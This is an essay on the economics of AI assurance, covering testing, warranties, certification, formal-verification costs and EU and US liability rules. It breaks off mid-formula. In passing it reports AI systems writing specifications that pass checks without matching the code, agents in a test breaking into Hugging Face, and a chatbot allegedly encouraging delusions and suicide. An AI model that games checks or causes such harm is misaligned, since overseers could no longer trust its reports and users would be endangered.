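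Proving part of a product correct can reduce the testing it needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a simple safety monitor for which a solver can determine the behaviour on 99.43% of the inputs it will meet. The tester then samples only the remaining 0.57%, where each trial is 176 times more informative. If the importer's supplier used ordinary, provably correct rules for 99% of shipments and a neural network for the difficult 1%, it could show an overall error rate below 0.1% with 29 error-free trials of the network, because the network could be wrong on up to 10% of its shipments without exceeding that rate. A general-purpose model can't be divided this way, because the same network handles every input.

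For the most dangerous uses, testing alone can't realistically show that even a narrow system is reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that passenger aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Supporting that figure would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

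### Reputation and warranties

Buyers might instead rely on a seller's wish to keep its good name. Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out what that costs. A trusted seller can always cut quality, keep charging the high price and pocket the savings until customers find out. It stays honest only if honest business is profitable enough to be worth protecting. Let c be the cost of the good product, c₀ the cost of a careless one, i the monthly interest rate and h the chance that customers notice the change in any month. The lowest price that keeps the seller honest is

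p = c + (i/h)(c − c₀)

Suppose the good customs system costs 40 cents a shipment, a careless one costs 10 cents and interest is 1% a month. If customers always notice carelessness within a month, a price of 40.3 cents is enough to keep the seller from switching to the careless system. If they have a 1% chance of noticing each month, the price must be 70 cents. At 0.1%, it must be $3.40, which is more than the importer would pay. Reputation therefore works worst for rare failures, and Shapiro gives safety features as an example of qualities that are hard to detect. A new seller has to accept the careless product's price until it has built a reputation, and in Shapiro's model its later profits only repay that early loss.

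*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) applies similar reasoning to companies that buy answers from AI models, check them and resell them. Customers cannot see how much checking a company does, but they leave for good when they get a hallucination (a false answer that the model presents as true). Companies check answers only if they value future business enough, and both checking and prices then rise with the share of customers who have a lot to lose from a false answer. In a numerical example, once these customers exceed about a quarter of the market, companies switch from a model that hallucinates 20% of the time to one that costs six times as much and hallucinates 13% of the time.

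Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that fields such as law and medicine will, on their own, bring about more careful checking. This depends on customers noticing every hallucination. At hallucination rates of 13% or 20%, customers would notice some fairly soon, but if the rate is one in a thousand, or only an expert can spot the errors, the threat of losing customers is much weaker.

A warranty avoids part of this problem because the buyer doesn't need to know the failure rate. Suppose a supplier promises to pay the importer $1,000 for each wrong code. This promise costs a good supplier $1.00 a shipment and a careless one $4.00, so the good supplier can break even at a price of $1.40, while the careless one needs $4.10. Because the warranty covers errors, the good supplier's narrow system costs the importer $2.40 in total, which is the $1.40 price plus $1.00 for the lost letter-writing. The general-purpose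 model has a full price of $4.02, so the importer buys the narrow system. Akerlof lists guarantees first among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality.

Shapiro considers warranties important but imperfect, noting that a washing machine may have a one-year guarantee when its owner expects it to last ten. Buyers can claim only for failures they discover and can prove. A customs ruling settles whether a tariff code was wrong, but a hospital and its supplier could argue for years over whether a tumour was visible on an old scan. A buyer with full cover also has less reason to describe its goods carefully. The seller has to know its own error rate. A seller that believed its rate was 0.1% when it was really 0.4% would lose $3.00 on every shipment at a price of $1.40, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying its customers' claims. An insurer that backed the warranty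 would have its own reason to check the error rate.

### Who pays the certifier

A certificate's value depends partly on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an American standard for secure computer systems, the government evaluated the products it intended to rely on. Europe's later scheme, ITSEC, made the vendor pay, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement. Anderson argues that this encouraged vendors to shop around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Laboratories could in theory lose their licences, but Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found none of the results satisfactory.

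Web privacy seals show that an assurance label can be a sign of a worse product. In the 2000s, thousands of websites paid a company called TRUSTe for the right to display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites, signed up for their emails and installed their downloads to look for spam and spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. The seal also seems to have attracted worse sites over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by later standards, compared with 3.4% of those certified in January 2006.

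TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. The comparison has weaknesses. SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, whereas TRUSTe's rules mainly covered what sites disclosed about their use of personal data, so a site could satisfy one and fail the other. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But later evidence supports his view that TRUSTe's enforcement was lax. Between 2006 and 2013, TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, according to the FTC (2015), the American consumer-protection regulator. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case and called the problems isolated (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

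The seal survived for years despite this. Edelman suggests that some users learned slowly and others never did, and cites a study of price-comparison sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. So a label can earn a premium without providing any assurance. This puts sellers of real assurance at a disadvantage, because they must pay for evidence and their imitators don't.

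BBBOnLine, a stricter seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local branch and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of 287 sites with the seal were untrustworthy, although the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year, about the same as TRUSTe, but it lost in the market to laxer certification. It had issued only 631 certificates, applicants faced long delays, and it later stopped accepting new ones.

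Several changes would make lax certification less profitable. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligent approvals and requiring them to publish complaints about the companies they certify. Anderson notes that insurers have run laboratories that test equipment for their member companies, which puts those who pay for failures in charge of the tests. Kaur wants independent bodies to keep test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. For customs software, the customs authority could choose the tester, supply secret cases from recent traffic, publish every result and repeat the test after each update. If vendors could still choose the tester, one that failed too many of them would lose business, even if it charged the same fee for a pass or a fail.

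Even an accurate certificate helps little if buyers don't understand it. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, certificates are always truthful, but only some users can interpret them, and the more reliable AI is also slower. If reliability is worth $1.00 to each user, the delay costs each user 20 cents, and only 15% understand the certificate, users on average see the reliable AI as worth 5 cents less than the unreliable one. The model has a "quality trap" in which both companies sell the unreliable version, although users and companies together would be better off if one company sold the reliable version. Standard formats help more buyers understand the certificate. Companies that buy AI in bulk can also hire someone to interpret it.

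### What people pay for a label

Experiments suggest that people will pay for a guarantee they understand. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, so participants were generally willing to pay the full expected cost of a leak. Those who chose to use personalised AI bid more than the label was worth to them, although theory predicted that they would bid less than other participants. However, the label was unusually strong because it removed the risk entirely, and the paper warns that many real labels could not be as clear. A certificate showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand times is a weaker promise and is harder to understand.

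Evidence on ordinary labels is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) examines whether mathematical proof affects people's trust in automated financial advice and their willingness to invest through it. Its review of earlier work includes a study of online shops in which web seals raised users' trust and a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect. In survey data from 2020, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors said certification was very important in choosing a financial adviser, but their answers didn't commit them to paying for it.

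Trust may also have more effect on whether people buy than on how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents to handle various parts of their lives. People who trusted AI more were more likely to name a monthly price above zero (odds ratio 1.52), but among those who did, trust had no significant effect on the amount. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work and $5 each for medicine, personal finance and household management. If people were thinking mainly about the harm a failure could do, they would presumably have offered more for medicine than for household management. The survey did not ask about certificates, but its results suggest that assurance might bring a consumer product more customers at the same price.

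Researchers often study buyers' preferences with choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in price and other features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used one to measure how much people value ethical principles in AI. It describes choice experiments as more reliable than other stated-preference methods, because participants have to give up one feature to get another. But when the choices are hypothetical, respondents don't have to pay for the safer product and can choose it just because it seems the responsible answer.

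*PRISM-X* (2026) used a procedure that removes this temptation. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, and the researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing it could buy access at cost, and anyone who bid less got nothing. Participants therefore do best by bidding what access is worth to them. If access costs $3, a person who values it at $5 but bids $2 loses the chance to buy it, and a person who values it at $2 but bids $4 pays $1 more than it is worth to them. Researchers could measure the assurance premium directly by using this procedure to offer the same assistant with and without a certificate. The result would still describe people spending their own money, whereas the manager in Anderson's account spends an employer's money and worries about being blamed.

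## What assurance costs to produce

A supplier will produce evidence only if it expects the assurance premium to cover the cost. The hospital example put that cost at $1.50 a scan, which makes prices easy to compare. But the supplier spends most of the money before its first sale or after an update, and it spends about the same amount whether it later reads a thousand scans or ten million.

The first expense for the importer's customs software is writing the specification, which means deciding which countries' tariffs the system covers, which shipments it should refer to a person, and what counts as a wrong code when experts disagree. The next is producing evidence that the software meets the specification. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 test cases without an error, and each case needs a correct answer to check against. If an expert who charges $100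 an hour needs 15 minutes to establish each answer, the answers cost about $75,000. An outside assessor also charges for choosing the cases, running the test and examining the supplier's methods.

The supplier has to repeat much of this whenever the system changes. When tariffs change, it retrains its network, so the old results no longer describe the network it sells. It also can't safely reuse the old test cases, because anyone who has seen which ones the system got wrong can tune the next version to pass them.

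### Aircraft software

In aviation software, costs rise quickly with the level of assurance. The DO-178B standard, since replaced by DO-178C, assigned each piece of aircraft software a level based on what would happen if it failed, and required more thorough work at higher levels. A cost study published by Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, estimated from industry experience how many lines of code a developer completes in a day. The last column converts these estimates into labour for a 10,000-line program, assuming 220 working days a year.

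| Level | Effect of a failure | Lines of code a day | Person-years for 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 3–12 | 3.8–15 |
| B | Hazardous | 8–20 | 2.3–5.7 |
| C | Major | 15–40 | 1.1–3.0 |
| D | Minor | 25–64 | 0.7–1.8 |

A line of code at level A takes roughly five to eight times as much labour as one at level D. The ranges are wide, and other cost models in the same study give lower estimates.

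Consultancies that help companies through certification often quote cost increases of only 25–40%. That percentage covers what certification adds for a company that already writes down its requirements and reviews and tests its code carefully. An experienced team can write solid embedded software at up to 16 lines a day without certifying it. If that team slowed to 12 lines a day at level A, its cost per line would rise by a third. A start-up that slowed to 12 lines a day from 60, written with little review, would see its cost per line rise fivefold. Many companies that sell AI are probably closer to the start-up.

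### The cost of proving a kernel correct

The seL4 microkernel is the best-documented case of a full mathematical proof of software. When its developers finished the first proof in 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and left out the assembly and startup code. The proof was 200,000 lines long, and a program called Isabelle checked it.

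The whole microkernel project took about 25 person-years. Heiser's *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs* (2009) divides this into two person-years for a prototype design, 12 for verifying the kernel and 10 for building tools and mathematical libraries. Writing the first version of the C code took two weeks. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives the cost per line, which depends heavily on how much of the research is included.

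| What the figure includes | Person-years | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| The whole project, with its research and tools | 25 | About $700 |
| Verifying the kernel | 12 | Under $350 |
| Verifying a similar kernel again, with the same team and tools | 8–10 | About $230 |

Measuring the extra cost of assurance directly requires a similar product without it, which these figures don't include. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) compares seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier microkernel built in a similar university setting by developers who made no claims about its reliability. Pistachio cost a third to a half as much per line as seL4, excluding seL4's one-off tools. By that comparison, assurance accounted for half to two-thirds of seL4's cost without those tools. The true share may be smaller, since the Pistachio figure leaves out the cost of finding and fixing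 bugs later.

The seL4 team argued that a proof was cheaper than the conventional route to high assurance, an evaluation at level 6 of the Common Criteria, but the team's own figures for that evaluation differ tenfold. Trustworthy Systems applies an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line to the kernel's 8,700 lines and gets $8.7 million. Heiser puts the evaluation at $87 million and seL4 at $6 million. The $87 million figure works out to $10,000 a line, so it looks like a misplaced decimal point. At $6 million, the proof was about 30% cheaper than the lower figure and 93% cheaper than the higher one.

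The smaller figure has better support. Green Hills, which sold a competing high-assurance kernel, estimated the full cost of its product at about $1,000 a line. Klein concedes that even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because Common Criteria evaluations deal mostly with security and include work other than verification.

The effort of proving a program correct by hand also rises roughly with the square of its size, according to *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*. If 12 person-years were enough for seL4, a program 100 times longer would need 120,000. Klein's answer was to keep the part that needs a proof small. In one design, a device connects a terminal to either of two secret networks without letting information pass between them. It runs copies of Linux with about a million lines of code each, but seL4 confines them, so only one other component, about 2,000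 lines long, has to be trusted.

A supplier of narrow AI can use the same approach. The customs supplier might verify only a small program that rejects codes missing from the current tariff and sends doubtful shipments to a person. The unverified neural network could still choose a valid code that is wrong for the shipment, so the supplier would also have to pay for tests.

### Auditing a company that makes general-purpose models

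*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies and estimates the cost of each, "with very high uncertainty". Such an audit covers far more than one product. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they know the field but also have an interest in its growth.

At the lowest level, auditors would spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and rely heavily on what the company told them. This might cost $300,000–$600,000 and support a statement such as "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." At the second level, which would cost $1 million or more, auditors would spend months collecting their own evidence and could catch a company that reported only flattering results. The top two levels, which require continuous access to the company, could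 cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues consider the third level very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible.

The importer would learn little from these audits about how accurately a model assigns tariff codes. The audits cover how a company handles several kinds of risk, including misuse of its models and theft of its data, and a company could handle them all well while its model got 0.4% of codes wrong.

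An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want thorough reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, a new review after each major release, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes faster. Automation could reduce the cost, but they add that spending more on computing for audits may make sense as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. The customs supplier has an easier task because it can leave a certified version alone until the tariff changes.

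### When AI writes the proofs

AI has made formal proofs about software much cheaper to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, which builds AI for verifying programs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a project that took a few weeks and covered 239 fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A fuzz test can show only that the inputs tried so far were harmless. The researchers restated what each test looks for as a mathematical property of the compiled program, Claude wrote a proof of that property, and a proof checker called Rocq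 confirmed it. Each test program is now proven to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs running on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. They do not cover other ways of calling the same libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee excludes multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code while a program runs) and hardware faults.

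Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering everything one x86 program does when it runs on Linux. Zellic, a security firm, and its partner V12 produced the proof by combining leading AI models with expert guidance.

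Anthropic's project was far too large for a team to do by hand. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, roughly 900 times the length of the first seL4 proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. But the proofs show only that the programs never crash, which is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4. Customs software that classified every shipment as the same product would pass, because a program can give wrong answers without crashing.

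An earlier project gives a rough idea of the labour saved. In February 2026, Theorem reported that AI had translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook on program proofs from one proof language to another, and that the translation had been verified. People spent about two days on it, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The comparison leaves out the cost of computing.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that language models suit writing proofs because invented nonsense does no harm: the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. He adds that, for most software, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of the proofs that would eliminate them. A hundredfold reduction in the cost of proofs would bring seL4's $350 a line down to $3.50 and make proofs worth buying for many products that nobody would have considered verifying before.

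The savings are much smaller for a neural network's judgement, because nobody can state formally what a tumour looks like and the networks are still too large for most verification tools. So cheap proofs mainly help with the ordinary code around the network, and a supplier benefits most if that code handles most cases. If provably correct rules handle 99% of the importer's shipments, as in the earlier example, the network needs only 29 error-free trials. Even if an expert needed an hour for each difficult case, the answers would cost $2,900 instead of $75,000.

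However, general-purpose models could also produce cheap proofs. One could write a program that applies the customs rules, prove it correct and give the importer both the program and the proof. Cheap proofs would therefore lower a narrow supplier's costs, but they would also make it cheaper for the importer to do without that supplier.

### Deciding what to prove

As proofs get cheaper, the specification makes up a larger share of the cost. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the specification and the mathematical model of the program are now the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, a firm that sells this expertise, but their evidence comes largely from other researchers' studies.

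In one study, researchers asked an AI to put a deliberately false statement into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The AI added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so a proof checker would accept a proof of the false statement.

Similar mistakes occur in specifications of real software. When leading AI models wrote formal specifications of working systems for a benchmark, nearly all the specifications followed the rules of the formal language, but they matched the actual code only about 46% of the time. Claude's specification of one component of the Etcd database passed every automatic check, but it was essentially copied from a research paper's appendix and had little to do with Etcd. AI reviewers can catch some of these mistakes, but in a study of specifications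 written by language models, they missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

Experts make these mistakes too. Heiser reports that the seL4 team found about 150 errors in the kernel's specification, nearly as many as in its C code. Anthropic's project avoided much of this difficulty by proving that programs don't crash, which is easy to specify. The project went further by using Claude to write an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that it followed a formal description of the language. The researchers still had to check whether that description was right, so they ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the remaining disagreements, around 850, were all known edge cases.

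A specification also leaves things out. *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct without human help. Someone outside the project later used Claude to look for bugs in the finished program, running it 105 million times. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the proved code had no memory errors, but there were two bugs outside the part the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs depend on.

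Kleppmann is more optimistic and correctly points out that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. But the work of writing proofs by hand is disappearing, so that comparison matters less. For the customs supplier, the hard part is turning a tariff written by lawyers into rules that a checker can use, and someone who understands customs law has to confirm that the rules mean the same thing as the tariff.

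### Spreading the cost over sales

Suppose the customs supplier spends $100,000 on the specification, $150,000 on proofs about its ordinary code and $150,000 on an outside assessor. It sells the system for four years and releases two versions a year, each of which needs a new $75,000 test. The eight tests cost $600,000, so assurance costs $1 million in total, or $250,000 a year if we ignore interest. These figures are invented. As before, each shipment costs 40 cents to process and each importer sends 200 shipments a year.

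| Shipments a year | Importers | Assurance cost per shipment | Lowest price that covers all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 250 | $5.00 | $5.40 |
| 154,000 | 770 | $1.62 | $2.02 |
| 500,000 | 2,500 | $0.50 | $0.90 |
| 5,000,000 | 25,000 | $0.05 | $0.45 |

An importer with $1,000 at stake would pay at most $2.02, so the supplier needs about 770 such customers. With only 250, it would lose money even though all of them wanted the assurance. The size of the market also limits how many suppliers can afford a certificate. One supplier could profit on 250,000 shipments a year, but two splitting them equally would each lose money, even if they charged the full $2.02.

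If AI made the proofs free, total assurance costs would fall by 15% and the supplier would need about 131,000 shipments a year to break even. Releasing one version a year instead of two would save twice as much and lower the break-even point to 108,000. The supplier would gain most by letting proved rules handle 99% of shipments, so that each test needed only 29 cases. It could then break even on about 65,000 shipments, provided its other costs stayed the same.

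A general-purpose seller can spread the cost of a company-wide audit over many more tasks. If the audit cost $5 million a year and the seller handled a billion tasks a year, it would add half a cent to each task. Matching the customs supplier's evidence would cost far more, because each kind of task needs its own specification and tests. At $250,000 a year for each kind, evidence for a thousand kinds of task would cost $250 million a year, and many of them would have too few buyers to pay for it.

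## How liability decides who pays for a failure

Companies will spend more on evidence if they have to pay for failures. In the buyer's rule, s is the share of the loss that falls on the buyer. For the importer, s is close to 100% unless the supplier has promised to reimburse the importer, because a wrong customs code harms nobody else. When the hospital's software misses a cancer, the patient suffers first, and liability law determines how much of the loss moves to the hospital or the supplier. The rest stays with the patient, who had no say in the choice of software.

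### One missed cancer under different rules

Suppose a missed cancer does $200,000 of harm. In every 10,000 scans, the $5 mammogram reader misses one cancer that it should have caught, and the 40-cent general-purpose model misses two. (These figures are invented.) The average harm per scan is then $20 with the reader and $40 with the general-purpose model. Preventing $20 of harm is clearly worth the extra $4.60, but the hospital saves money by buying the reader only if it bears more than 23% of the loss, or a larger share if it would also use the general-purpose model's letters.

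Under negligence law, the patient must show that the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. If a court accepts using the unchecked general-purpose model as reasonable care, the hospital owes nothing. If the court decides that a careful hospital would have bought the reader, the hospital must pay for the cancers that the model missed and the reader would have caught. A hospital that buys the reader owes nothing for the cancers the reader still misses, so those patients bear their own losses.

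Under strict product liability, the patient has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The supplier pays, and it raises its price to cover the claims it expects. The table assumes that every miss counts as a defect, every patient files a claim, and suppliers pass on the whole cost.

| Rule | Hospital's cost per scan, general-purpose model | Hospital's cost per scan, reader |
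|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0.40 | $5.00 |
| Negligence, if either product counts as reasonable care | $0.40 | $5.00 |
| Negligence, if only the reader counts | $20.40 | $5.00 |
| Hospital liable for every miss | $40.40 | $25.00 |
| Supplier liable for every miss | $40.40 | $25.00 |

The last two rules cost the hospital the same amount but differ in who pays for assurance. A hospital that is liable for every miss needs to know each product's failure rate, so it has a reason to pay for evidence. If the supplier is liable, the hospital can simply compare prices, because the supplier covers the losses from any miss. The supplier then has to pay for the testing, because it can't set a sensible price without knowing how often its product fails.

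Contracts can move the loss again. A supplier may disclaim responsibility for errors or offer an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the hospital. Suppose each supplier caps its indemnity at one year's fees and the hospital reads 20,000 scans a year. The general-purpose supplier would pay at most $8,000 towards a $200,000 claim, while the reader's supplier would pay up to $100,000. For purely financial losses like the importer's, the contract usually matters most. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses from its AI agent.

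All these rules have less effect when few victims claim. At Zellinger and Thomson's rate of one claim for every 1,500 diagnostic errors, a hospital liable for every miss would save only about a cent a scan by using the reader. Patients whose doctors miss a cancer probably claim more often than that, but they would have to claim about 345 times as often before the hospital had a financial reason to buy the reader.

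### The European directive

The European Union is extending strict liability to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It would cover the hospital's patient but not the importer, a company that has lost money. It therefore gives the customs supplier no new reason to produce evidence.

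A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the seller presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and whether it keeps learning after it is sold. Missing one cancer in 10,000 scans does not obviously make a scan-reading AI with a published error rate defective, but courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so. The supplier of a general-purpose model might forbid medical use in its terms, but a patient could argue that hospitals were sure to try it anyway.

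However, a product is not defective merely because a better one is on sale, so the patient can't win just by showing that the better product would have caught the tumour. This limits how much the directive can help narrow suppliers, since their main argument is often that their product fails less.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has presented a plausible case, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It will presume a defect if:

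- the supplier fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

Test records therefore become useful to the supplier as well as the buyer. The supplier of the mammogram reader can show the court results from scans that it didn't choose, while the general-purpose supplier may never have tested its model on mammograms. Records can also help the patient's case, for example if they show that the supplier knew its software missed small tumours. But a supplier that avoided testing for this reason would have little evidence to rebut a presumption of defect.

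A certificate is not a defence in itself. One defence covers defects that exist because the law required the feature that caused the harm. Another covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A supplier may be able to use a certificate to help persuade a court that a product was as safe as people could expect, but if the court finds a defect anyway, the supplier has to pay. A lax certificate may impress buyers but give the supplier very little protection in court.

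Suppliers also remain responsible for defects caused by their own updates or by failing to issue an update needed for safety. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that an update released after the new rules start to apply may bring an older product under them. A supplier of narrow AI that changes its product once a year has fewer versions to defend than a company that changes its model every few weeks.

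Many products combine the two kinds of AI. If a medical software company builds a mammogram reader on a general-purpose model and sells it under its own name, the company is liable for the whole product. The model supplier is also liable if the model was defective, unless the defect came from the company's design or instructions. The patient can claim the full amount from either, and no contract can reduce what the patient is owed. The company may be able to recover some of the money from the model supplier under national law. But if the supplier of a software component is a small business, its customer can agree in advance not to seek repayment. That makes it easier for a small supplier of narrow AI to sell its component, but the customer should want good evidence before accepting the risk.

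The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. The national laws will also differ. Finland doesn't allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, and Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex products. Courts may have to decide whether that wording is allowed, since the directive generally forbids national laws that are stricter or more lenient than its text.

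A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring claims that depend on fault. The European Commission abandoned it in early 2025. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is divided over the idea. A Green MEP who favours new rules remarked that people never call it innovative when a phone charger explodes in their house.

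### Negligence and the American lawsuits

In the United States, courts can consider voluntary standards when deciding what counts as reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, could therefore carry legal weight. If a patient sued, a hospital or supplier could cite its compliance with the framework as evidence of reasonable care, and the patient could cite any failure to comply.

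Following common practice does not always protect a buyer from liability for negligence. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not equipping the boat with a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of it. By the same reasoning, a court could fault the hospital for refusing to spend $4.60 to avoid $20 of expected harm, even if no other hospital had bought the reader. In this respect, negligence law could help a narrow supplier more than the European directive does.

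Kierans and colleagues also propose limiting the liability of certified developers, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. If certification capped the supplier's liability at $50,000 per missed cancer, the expected cost of claims under strict liability would fall from $20 a scan to $5. The certificate would be worth $15 a scan to the supplier, but each patient whose cancer was missed would bear the other $150,000. A cap can therefore create strong demand for certificates while weakening the supplier's reason to make the product safer than the certificate requires.

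Several states are trying to hold a general-purpose supplier responsible. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". California filed a separate suit in November over a test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

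These claims are pending. If they succeed, suppliers could face large costs even when few injured people sue. General-purpose suppliers might respond by testing more. They might also raise prices or refuse risky tasks, which would help competitors that sell narrow AI.

### When failures cost the deployer little

Catalini and colleagues model how a company that uses AI decides what to spend on verification. The company takes the volume of work and the quality of the AI as given. It then chooses a budget, B, to minimise the sum of its spending and its expected liability. In simpler notation than theirs, it minimises

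B + ℓ·q·N·(1 − f(B))

Here N is the number of tasks, q is the share the AI gets wrong, f(B) is the share the company can verify with its budget, and ℓ is what each unverified failure costs the company. If ℓ is zero, verification has no benefit to the company, so it spends as little as it can.

A company can stop spending on verification well before its liability falls to zero. Suppose it uses AI for a million tasks a year, 1% of them go wrong, and each failure does $1,000 of harm. Suppose also that spending B on verification covers a share B/(B + $100,000) of the tasks, so the first $100,000 covers half of them and each further dollar covers less than the one before.

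| Company's cost per failure | Best budget | Share of work verified |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $900,000 | 90% |
| $100 | $216,000 | 68% |
| $10 | $0 | 0% |

A company that bears only 1% of the harm verifies nothing. Better AI has a similar effect. A company that paid $100 per failure would also stop verifying if the failure rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, although each remaining failure would do as much harm as before.

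Catalini and colleagues add that verification produces tools and knowledge that other companies can use. Each company pays for its own verification but receives only part of the benefit, so companies do too little of it. They recommend strict liability, mandatory insurance and required audit trails, which would make companies willing to pay for verification. They also want legal protection for systems shown to be easier to oversee, for example through independent audits. That would give a certificate more legal force than it has under the European directive.

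The paper only sketches this mechanism and leaves the full treatment for a later version. It does not estimate how much liability companies bear now.

### Model suppliers and the companies that build on them

Catalini and colleagues treat the company using the AI as a single decision-maker. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) separates the supplier of a general-purpose model from the companies that build products on it. In one example, those companies are competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over fees. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for customers. In Tsoy's main model, only the agencies pay for accidents.

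Each agency's accident cost per unit of output is

b/(k + n^ρ)^β

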